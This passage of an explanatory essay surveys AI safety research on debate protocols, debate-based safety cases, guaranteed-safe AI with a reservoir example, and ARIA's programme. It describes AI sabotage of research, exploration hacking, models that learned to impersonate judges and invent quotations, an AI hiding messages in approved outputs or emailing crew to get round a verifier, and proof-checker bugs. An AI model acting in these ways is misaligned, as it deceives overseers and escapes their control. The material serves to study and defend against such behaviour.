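This is a game in which Alice chooses *x*₁, Bob chooses *x*₂, and so on, and the judge does the quick check at the end. If the answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and otherwise Bob can win whatever Alice does.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge always gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude that the judge's weakness needn't limit what people can get from an AI if, in real debates, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true depends on people and on the subject.

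The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the calculation has 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to identify Bob's step and three more to check it. The paper proves that for any problem that debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

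### When nobody can find the mistake

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong. A real debater in Bob's position might know that Alice's conclusion is false without being able to find the false step.

Suppose *x* is a 600-digit product of two different 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that *x* isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice claims that *x* is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of *x*, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses correctly, he has to guess again among ten smaller ranges, so he will almost certainly challenge a true claim eventually and lose.

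Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after such arguments appeared in experiments. Because of this problem, the original theorem guarantees little when both debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument. She has to list every step showing that a range contains no factors, rather than just claim it, and Bob then points to a faulty step. An honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the task, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

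The new assumption is that there is a complete argument short enough for Alice to write down, and that careful people could check it if they had time to read it all. An AI that reaches the right answer through something like intuition may have no such argument. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how every piece works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

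The 2023 protocol also allows for people who disagree. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because she thinks it is flawed. She estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close to 75%.

Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument, so the theorem needs a limit on their effect. If every estimate is off by at most *e*, the probability of reaching a given conclusion may change by at most *K* × *e*, for some fixed *K*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². That number can be fixed and still be enormous. With *K* = 1, the protocol as printed asks for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem by computer, using different constants.)

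### Betting on where the mistake is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to let Alice summarise again without forcing Bob to find her mistake. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and bets on whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

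In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose that the debate stops there and somebody checks the range Alice picked. If she bet that 90% was too low, she wins 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so her average winnings are

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

An honest Alice who knows which of her claims are true can win such bets whenever Bob's estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates good enough to stop a dishonest Alice from profiting on average. The amount of work he needs to find them is limited by how much work Alice does.

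Some honest arguments look just like obfuscated ones. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 essential steps. Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true and still maintain that there is a mistake somewhere. Alice knows that every step is true, but she can win only 0.001 points by betting on any one of them.

The theorem therefore assumes that Alice can find a "stable" argument. If every smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

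Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

for some fairly small number *ρ*. When a conclusion needs all ten of its supporting claims, *ρ* is 10. When it needs only a majority of studies to support it, and two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the result. If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. This makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't make it approve false claims.

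The guarantee can also require a lot of work from Bob. The limit on his work includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of claims in each round. With ten claims, this factor is about a billion. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every level of argument. With *ρ* = 4 and nine levels, it is about a millionth of a point, which is a very weak training signal.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026. Two of them then led work on a simpler protocol that requires the same kind of stability.

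In that protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob doesn't estimate anything. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support some conclusion, and says that 66 do. If most of them don't, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single mistake would overturn her claim, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive and Alice loses.

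Each paper's claim may depend on further claims, and Bob must pick a false one at every level. With *d* levels, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, this minimum is one in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. To check everything, he would have to look at 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

This guarantee is stronger than the one from 2025 because it holds for each question rather than on average, and because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy may depend on how Alice lies. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by requesting or predicting individual judgements. Any such protocol needs roughly *ρᵈ* requested or predicted judgements to check an argument of this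 kind, counting Bob's as well as the judge's. A better protocol would need to use some regularity in how people judge.

All of these protocols need a reliable judge. A debate can end on any of a huge number of small questions, and the debaters influence which one. If a human judge is wrong about 1% of these questions, a dishonest debater may be able to steer every debate towards that 1%. Adding more levels of argument doesn't help if the judge is wrong about the question the debate ends on. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge gives wrong answers to some set of questions.

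### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't do serious harm in its intended setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible safety case for a somewhat superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. It focuses on the risk that the AI might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

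In this plan, the AI works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. They train the AI through debate beforehand and keep training it while it is in use. The argument that this is safe has four main claims: the AI has become good at debate, an AI that is good at debate gives mostly correct answers, the AI will keep giving mostly correct answers during use, and its remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster.

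These claims depend on more detailed premises, which need very different kinds of support.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power could play the debate game almost perfectly | Proof |
| Training has stopped improving the models | Observations of training |
| The models haven't avoided strategies that training would have rewarded | No reliable method yet |
| Near-perfect debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Proof |
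| Small errors don't change those answers | Left blank |
| Examining every possible argument would usually lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| Human judges make few systematic mistakes | Trial debates |
| The model that stands in for human judges in training imitates them accurately | Tests of its ability to deceive |
| The AI doesn't get less honest during use | Evidence that developers have set up continued training properly |
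| A few mistakes can't cause a disaster | Security and the limits on what the AI can do |

The two premises that need proofs are about the debate game, so developers could reuse the proofs for any AI that plays it. Most of the other premises are about a particular AI, its training, its judges or its data centre, and developers would have to establish them again for each new system. A general theorem therefore supports part of an argument that is specific to one system.

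The third premise is the largest gap. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would defeat Alice's argument but doesn't want people to learn about it. If he never uses it, training never rewards it, and he keeps losing debates he could have won. Researchers call this "exploration hacking". The debate theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. Buhl and colleagues suggest several possible methods for detecting exploration hacking, such as continuing to train Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If he doesn't start winning much more often, that is some evidence that Alice wasn't holding back.

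Even the proofs can contain errors. Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on prover-estimator debate before its publication, and the first public version of that protocol had the faulty theorem. A company that relied on it would have had a gap in its safety case without knowing. The protocol may also let Alice use the same term in two senses in different parts of her argument, because a judge who sees only one small claim wouldn't notice.

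The plan covers only questions about AI research that don't require value judgements, so it avoids much of the disagreement about alignment targets. It also applies only to "low-stakes" settings, where the AI can't do much damage before developers retrain it. An AI that could cause a catastrophe with one action would need a different argument, because debate training only limits how often the AI is wrong. Buhl and colleagues don't think anybody can yet make a strong case of this kind.

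*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for departing from how safety-critical industries use safety cases. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but alignment researchers tend to write one after development to justify releasing the system. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism, because it determines how developers would train the AI and what they would do while it is in use.

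### Debate in practice

In a simple first experiment, Irving and colleagues had a judge identify handwritten digits from only six pixels, and competition between two debaters raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later experiments use language models, usually in free-form arguments rather than the protocols in the theorems, so they test whether debate helps in general but not whether the guarantees hold.

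Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied training with debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge scores the answers. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one set of runs it saw only the solution, and in another it also saw an objection from a critic, played by the same model that wrote the solutions.

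Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the decline could matter a lot for tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, because developers can't tell when to stop training.

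When the critic could write as much as it liked, it also learned to produce long objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting it to 150 words or fewer prevented this but could also keep it from explaining a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first debater reply largely compensated for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

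*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems. It used five pairs of models, without further training, and a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three pairs, though one of them gained 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic made no clear difference for the other two pairs.

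Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition suggests a limit on how weak a judge can be, since a judge that can't check even small claims has to trust whoever makes them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect on the judges, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single objection.

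Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped human judges more than it helped most of the AI judges. Across their experiments, 507 people answered two-choice questions about science and technology, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They answered before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

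| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people with weighted votes | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions where guessing would be right half the time. Each side had only three turns of at most 100 words, so longer debates might work better. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant.

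They also let groups of similar AI judges discuss their answers. Outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, so adding more judges may not fix a judge's blind spots. However, the pattern reversed when the groups contained different models.

### How many messages agreement takes

A person can use a debate to find out whether an AI's answer is right, but the AI also needs to learn what people want from it. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long this takes when everyone is honest and rational and wants to agree.

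There are *M* tasks and *N* agents, including at least one person and one AI. Each task has up to *D* possible states of the world, and a function gives each state a value from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimate of the value, and update their beliefs after each one. They succeed if, for every task, their estimates end up within *ε* of each other with probability greater than 1 − *δ*.

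This builds on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Two rational agents have a "common prior" if they would have the same beliefs given the same information. Aumann proved that such agents must agree once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later showed that they can agree approximately after O(1/(*δε*²)) messages, where the O leaves out constant factors, however many states there are.

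Nayebi argues that a person and an AI can't be expected to have a common prior, and proves that without one they can still agree after

O(*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²))

messages. For one task and two agents, this simplifies to O(*D* + 1/(*ε*²*δ*²)).

Suppose that the dental practice has 40 appointment slots in a week, each either free or taken. There are then 2⁴⁰ possible calendars. If the manager and the appointment assistant want their estimates of the calendar's value to be within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, the formulas give these numbers, leaving out constants:

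| | Formula | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| With a common prior | 1/(*δε*²) | 1,000 |
| Without one | *D* + 1/(*ε*²*δ*²) | about 1.1 trillion |

At a million messages a second, the first number would take a thousandth of a second and the second about 13 days. One more slot in the calendar would roughly double the second number, since nearly all of it comes from *D* and the other term is only 10,000.

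This result is an upper limit, apart from constants, on the number of messages Nayebi's procedure needs. A better procedure might need far fewer, so the formula doesn't prove that a large number of states makes agreement slow.

Nayebi's lower bound shows that no procedure can make agreement fast if the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. When tasks are unrelated, agreeing on one doesn't help with the others. Agreeing about appointments, for example, doesn't help the manager and the assistant agree on how to handle complaints, so each additional task requires at least one more message. Nayebi's own procedure becomes exponentially slower when the agents have limited computing power and their messages are sometimes garbled.

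Developers can't avoid this burden by building a smarter AI, but they can ask it to agree with people about fewer things. In Nayebi's upper bound, cutting the number of tasks to a tenth divides the first term by 10 and the second by 1,000. Cutting the number of agents to a tenth divides the first term by 100 and the second by ten million. This is another reason to prefer a page of rules from one manager to a complete account of everyone's values.

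### Is agreement a good model of alignment?

Nayebi presents the framework as a best case. If honest and perfectly rational agents need too many messages, real people and AI systems are unlikely to need fewer. This is a good argument about any form of alignment that requires people and AI to agree in this way, but many forms don't require such agreement.

The practice manager wants only acceptable behaviour from the assistant, so the two don't have to agree on the value of every calendar. The manager can send one message with a rule, such as never booking two patients into the same slot, that applies to all 2⁴⁰ calendars. The assistant can also ask the manager about unusual cases when they come up, and most possible calendars never will.

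Agreement also isn't enough for alignment, because an AI could know exactly how much people value an outcome and still pursue something else. The framework excludes this possibility by assuming that the agents report their estimates honestly and want to cooperate, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. It also treats the agents symmetrically, so the manager and the assistant succeed just as well if the manager adopts the assistant's opinion. An AI that was very good at changing people's minds could therefore meet Nayebi's condition quickly.

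Nayebi describes debate as a special case in which two agents have to agree exactly. This seems a poor fit, because debaters are opponents and have no reason to agree. Alice and Bob can disagree about the number of primes throughout the debate, and the judge still finds out that Alice is wrong by checking whether 15 is prime.

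## What does a mathematical safety guarantee cover in the real world?

To catch Alice, the judge only had to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Many questions about safety concern what an AI's actions will do to rivers, roads or people, and nobody can answer those without some description of how the world works. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed writing that description as mathematics, so that a computer could prove an AI's actions safe in the world it describes. Their framework has three parts:

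- a world model of the setting in which the AI will act;
- a safety specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The result looks much like the formula for the dental practice's appointment assistant, except that a set *W* of possible worlds replaces the deployment conditions:

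Pr(*S* violates *T* in *w*) ≤ *ε* for every *w* in *W*

Modellers can use a set of possibilities when they can't put a probability on something, such as what a person will do next. They can include everything the person might do and require the AI to be safe in every case.

The framework makes no assumptions about how the AI works inside, but someone must supply a new world model and specification for each use. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch several examples.

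| AI system | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translator from one programming language to another | What inputs the program can receive and what attackers can do | The new program does the same as the old one and has none of the listed security flaws |
| Self-driving car | Roads, weather, and the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians | A ranked set of driving rules |
| Screener of DNA orders | How molecular structures cause disease | It rejects sequences that could help to make a pathogen |

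A programmer could write out much of the first row today, but nobody knows how to write out all of the third. The framework is therefore a general template, and each guarantee it produces is a conditional theorem about one system. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such guarantees, because the verifier can reject any system it can't prove safe.

### A reservoir and a storm

Suppose an AI decides each hour how much water to release from a reservoir. Its developers trained it to sell electricity when prices are high, so it tends to keep the reservoir full. The engineers want to be sure the reservoir never overflows.

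Let *v* be the volume of water, *i* the inflow during an hour and *r* the release, all in millions of cubic metres. The engineers' world model is

*v*(next hour) = *v* + *i* − *r*, where 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ *r* ≤ 5

The limits on *i* come from rainfall records, and the limits on *r* come from the size of the gates. The specification requires *v* ≤ 100 at every hour. To meet it, the engineers put a simple rule between the AI and the gates. Whenever the volume is above 96, the gates release at least 4, regardless of the AI's command.

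The proof has two cases:

- If the volume is 96 or less, at most 4 can flow in, so it will be at most 100 an hour later even if the AI releases nothing.
- If the volume is between 96 and 100, at least 4 flows out and at most 4 flows in, so it doesn't rise.

A reservoir that starts at or below 100 therefore never rises above 100, and *ε* is zero. The proof would hold even if the AI chose its releases at random or tried to flood the valley, as long as it could act only through the gates.

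Now a storm brings in 7 an hour. If the volume is 96 and the AI releases nothing, it will be 103 an hour later. Opening the gates fully at 96 only delays the overflow, since the volume then goes to 98, 100 and 102. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that *i* ≤ 4 is no longer true.

The engineers can allow for worse weather. Suppose the new model permits an inflow of 7 for up to six hours in any week, and 4 the rest of the time. They change the rule so that the gates open fully whenever the volume is above 83. In the worst case, the storm begins when the volume is exactly 83 and the AI is releasing nothing. The volume jumps to 90, then rises by 2 in each of the next five hours and stops at 100. This guarantee covers more kinds of weather, but it still doesn't hold if the storm lasts a seventh hour. The AI also has to start emptying the reservoir at a volume 13 million cubic metres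 lower than before, which reduces the electricity the dam can generate.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much a possible error in the model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong in any one hour with probability at most *q*, the guarantee holds for *n* hours with probability at least

(1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

Suppose that 50 years of hourly records, or 438,000 hours, contain no inflow above 4. If each hour were independent of the others, the engineers could be 95% confident that *q* was below about seven in a million. A year has 8,760 hours, so they could say only that the original guarantee had at least about a 94% chance of holding for a year. Storms last for hours and the climate is changing, so the true uncertainty is larger. A more careful proof wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it is about how much rain will fall.

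Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that compares the model with what is happening, and a backup system that takes over when the two differ. A monitor at the dam could detect the unexpected inflow, open the gates and warn the people downstream. If the volume was 96, they would have about two hours before it passed the limit.

The specification has a gap too, because it doesn't mention the village below the dam, which a release of 5 might flood. If the engineers add a rule that *r* must never exceed 3, no controller can satisfy both rules, since the inflow may be 4 every hour. The verifier can expose this conflict, but people have to decide whom to protect.

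A capable AI, unlike a storm, might look for gaps in the model. If the AI could also send emails, it could ask the maintenance crew to close the gates for painting. The engineers would then have to model the crew as well, or stop the AI from writing to them. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to restrict the AI, so that nothing it produces reaches the world until the verifier has approved it.

Approved outputs can still carry hidden messages. By choosing among five gate settings each hour, the AI could encode about 56 bits a day, enough for eight characters of text. Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the verifier could also require a proof that the AI's answer is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it. For the reservoir, this would need a specification that only one schedule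 satisfies.

### Can anybody model the things that matter most?

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that people facing a superintelligent adversary should make harms such as a designer pandemic impossible under the laws of physics, since no AI can break those laws. His earlier proposals with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro included machines for making DNA that come with a mathematical proof that they can't produce anything dangerous.

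In a long critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson replied that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

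Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have adequate models of the threats people worry about most. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect somebody, scientists would have to simulate years of activity in a human body's roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. It isn't even clear whose minds a model of misinformation should include, because a chatbot's false claim might end up in a political speech or an email to anybody on Earth.

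A perfect model would also need data about the present state of the world. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to record the structure of about a millionth of a human brain. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this problem only in a footnote, where they suggest using cautious estimates of what nobody can measure.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds made similar objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test whether their software has the properties they want. He argued that large neural networks are far too big to verify, and that adding a world model just moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. He thought proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

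Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. Engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, and they don't always need to simulate a system to prove something about it. For example, a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy *E*, so it can never move further from its resting point than

√(2*E*/*k*)

where *k* is the stiffness of the spring. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres, for ever. The proof about the reservoir works in the same way, since it relies on the conservation of water and doesn't predict the weather.

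This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee needs a perfect simulation. It helps less when nobody knows of a simple limit that implies safety. Omohundro also said that physicists have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday life. Even if they do, a biologist can't learn from that theory which proteins are in a patient's cells.

Ammann tried to find a simple safety test for viruses. She argued that scientists could check every protein a virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could help it get in. This would show that the virus can't infect people, without scientists having to predict its effects. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable if the aim is only to avoid approving anything dangerous. But it would have to cover every way a virus can do harm. For example, a virus that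 killed wheat could cause a famine without entering a human cell.

A narrower guarantee is much easier to get. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably can't make any pathogen on a given list. An engineer could prove that a program compares each order with the list and refuses any match. That proof would involve no biology, and it would give no protection against a pathogen that wasn't on the list.

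On the size of neural networks, Ammann replied that the framework checks what large AI models produce, as the rule at the dam checks the AI's requests, and doesn't try to prove things about the models themselves. She also accepted that the framework suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is a poor way to make chatbots safe. Each application would be narrow, but the same procedure could produce many of them.

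Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about dangerous general-purpose AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He thought monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if people had a real guarantee, and he called the whole programme "vaporware" pending a demonstration.

His first complaint seems right, and it is the main limit on the framework as a general solution. If an AI's most dangerous ability is persuading people, its developers would need a cautious model of human psychology, and nobody has proposed a convincing one. His complaint about monitoring is weaker, because engineers have a good reason to measure rainfall when a guarantee depends on a limit on it.

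### A £59 million test

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has spent more than two years trying to produce the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for the programme, which now has £59 million. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper". Copies of the most capable AI models would help experts write a world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. Nobody would deploy the controller until a simple, trusted program had checked the proof.

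Dalrymple hoped to show that this was a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. It was universal in that one procedure would serve many industries. The first uses still had to be things people already understood in principle and that weren't too chaotic to predict, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

Under the plan, if gatekeepers worked well enough, the leading developers might agree to use their most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world was better protected against rogue AI. Dalrymple thought such an agreement could hold if achieving that protection took less than 15 years and AI behind gatekeepers delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

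In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon be able to write specifications and proofs without special training, and that the money would therefore do more good if spent on better tools for them.

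ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for uses involving physical equipment. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the aim had been to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. By then, companies were already making high-risk AI openly available.

Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director and published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she confirmed that £18 million had moved from training models to building tools. She wrote that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. One reason for starting there was HACMS, an earlier American military programme that put verified software into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The software held up when professional hackers attacked it. The work was slow, and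 Ammann hopes AI can speed it up.

ARIA changed course because AI was improving quickly and an agreement looked unlikely, not because it had built a gatekeeper for a power grid and seen it fail. So the programme hasn't shown that gatekeepers fail, or that one can control a powerful AI in the physical world. Some smaller projects on physical systems continued, including one on the supply of medicines, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

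The new plan changes what the guarantees are about. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network. It could protect a water company from any attacker, human or AI, however clever. The protection could be this general because it would guarantee very little about the attacker. An AI that couldn't get through the firewall would be no better aligned than before, and it could still phone an employee and ask for a password.

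Cybersecurity also avoids some of the modelling problems that Dickson described, because engineers can inspect every detail of a program, which nobody can do with a cell. But they can't model every computer on the internet. One reader of Dickson's critique gave the example of a program that sends a series of harmless-looking requests to somebody else's database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. Proving that a program will never do this would require knowing about the bug.

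### When proofs become cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that proving even simple facts about software took highly specialised work. They expected AI to do more of this work, and so did Omohundro, who cited forecasts that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the result on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

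*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under half an hour. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

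This shows why people can use a proof from an AI they don't trust. Claude's honesty and goals don't matter, because the checkers would have rejected a false step from anyone. The proof also weakens one of Dickson's objections, that AI wouldn't be able to help with verification until it was too late. But he had already expected AI to be better at finding proofs than at writing models and specifications, and proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require a model of the physical world.

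Neural networks may still be too big to verify. At 50 characters per line, the whole Riemann proof would take up less than a gigabyte, but Leike estimates that just stating what to prove about a large language model could take 175 gigabytes. It is also impossible to prove that a network never misbehaves if it sometimes does.

Proof checkers can themselves have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models found a series of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might use such a bug to get a false proof accepted, although Breitner hadn't seen one try without being told to. Programmers responded by writing more independent checkers, of which there are now 36, and by proving that some of them work correctly.

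No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. The communities' first listed reason for trusting the proof was that experts in number theory had carefully examined the statement of the hypothesis. That statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in print more than a year earlier, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to make their job easier.

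Alpöge's release also proved versions of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions and included its own statements of them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all the statements, a little over 20 lines in total, and removes one condition at a time. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would make two of the statements false, because some of these functions equal zero at points that the strict inequality excludes.

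An error of that kind would probably be noticed, since nobody can prove a false statement. Errors that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and gives nobody a reason to look for the mistake. Suppose the engineers at the dam accidentally require the volume to be at most 100 only at noon each day. An AI might correctly prove that a controller meets this requirement, even if the controller lets the reservoir overflow every night.

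A faulty world model can make a proof worthless in the same way. If one engineer writes that the inflow is at most 4 and another that it is at least 5, no inflow satisfies both conditions. Every controller is then "safe" in every world the model allows, because the model allows none. The engineers can catch this mistake by asking for a proof that at least one world fits the model, and they can check whether the model allows the rainfall in old records. But they can't prove by mathematics alone that the limit on inflow should have been 7.

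This matters more when AI writes the models as well as the proofs. In the November interview, Dalrymple noted that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. An AI that earns rewards for finished proofs could still make its job easier by proposing a weaker specification or a model of the world with less rain. In Ammann's words, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of ARIA's funding is for tools that help people check them. The engineers could also write the model and the specification themselves before the AI starts work, as mathematicians had done for the Riemann hypothesis.

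Amazon's cloud computing business uses a language called Cedar to write rules about who may see or change what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it has certain security properties, such as that a rule forbidding access always overrides a rule allowing it. The proof covers every possible set of rules and every request, which no amount of testing could do.

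However, the program that customers run is separate from the model, and Amazon only tests that the two behave alike. The engineers send the same requests to both and compare the results, so they could miss a rare difference. The proof also doesn't cover whether a customer has written the right rules. If the manager of the dental practice accidentally writes a rule that lets every patient read every other patient's records, Cedar will follow it.

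## Do alignment methods and safety results carry over between systems?

Amazon's engineers proved their theorem about Cedar once, and it holds for every set of rules a customer might write. By contrast, most evidence about AI safety comes from testing one model in a limited number of situations, and developers keep replacing their models. A method for aligning a whole class of systems is only useful if what works for some of them also works for the others.

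### Safety depends on the setting

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked safely for years in Ariane 4. The software failed in the new rocket because Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster, which produced a number too large for the space set aside to store it. The guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

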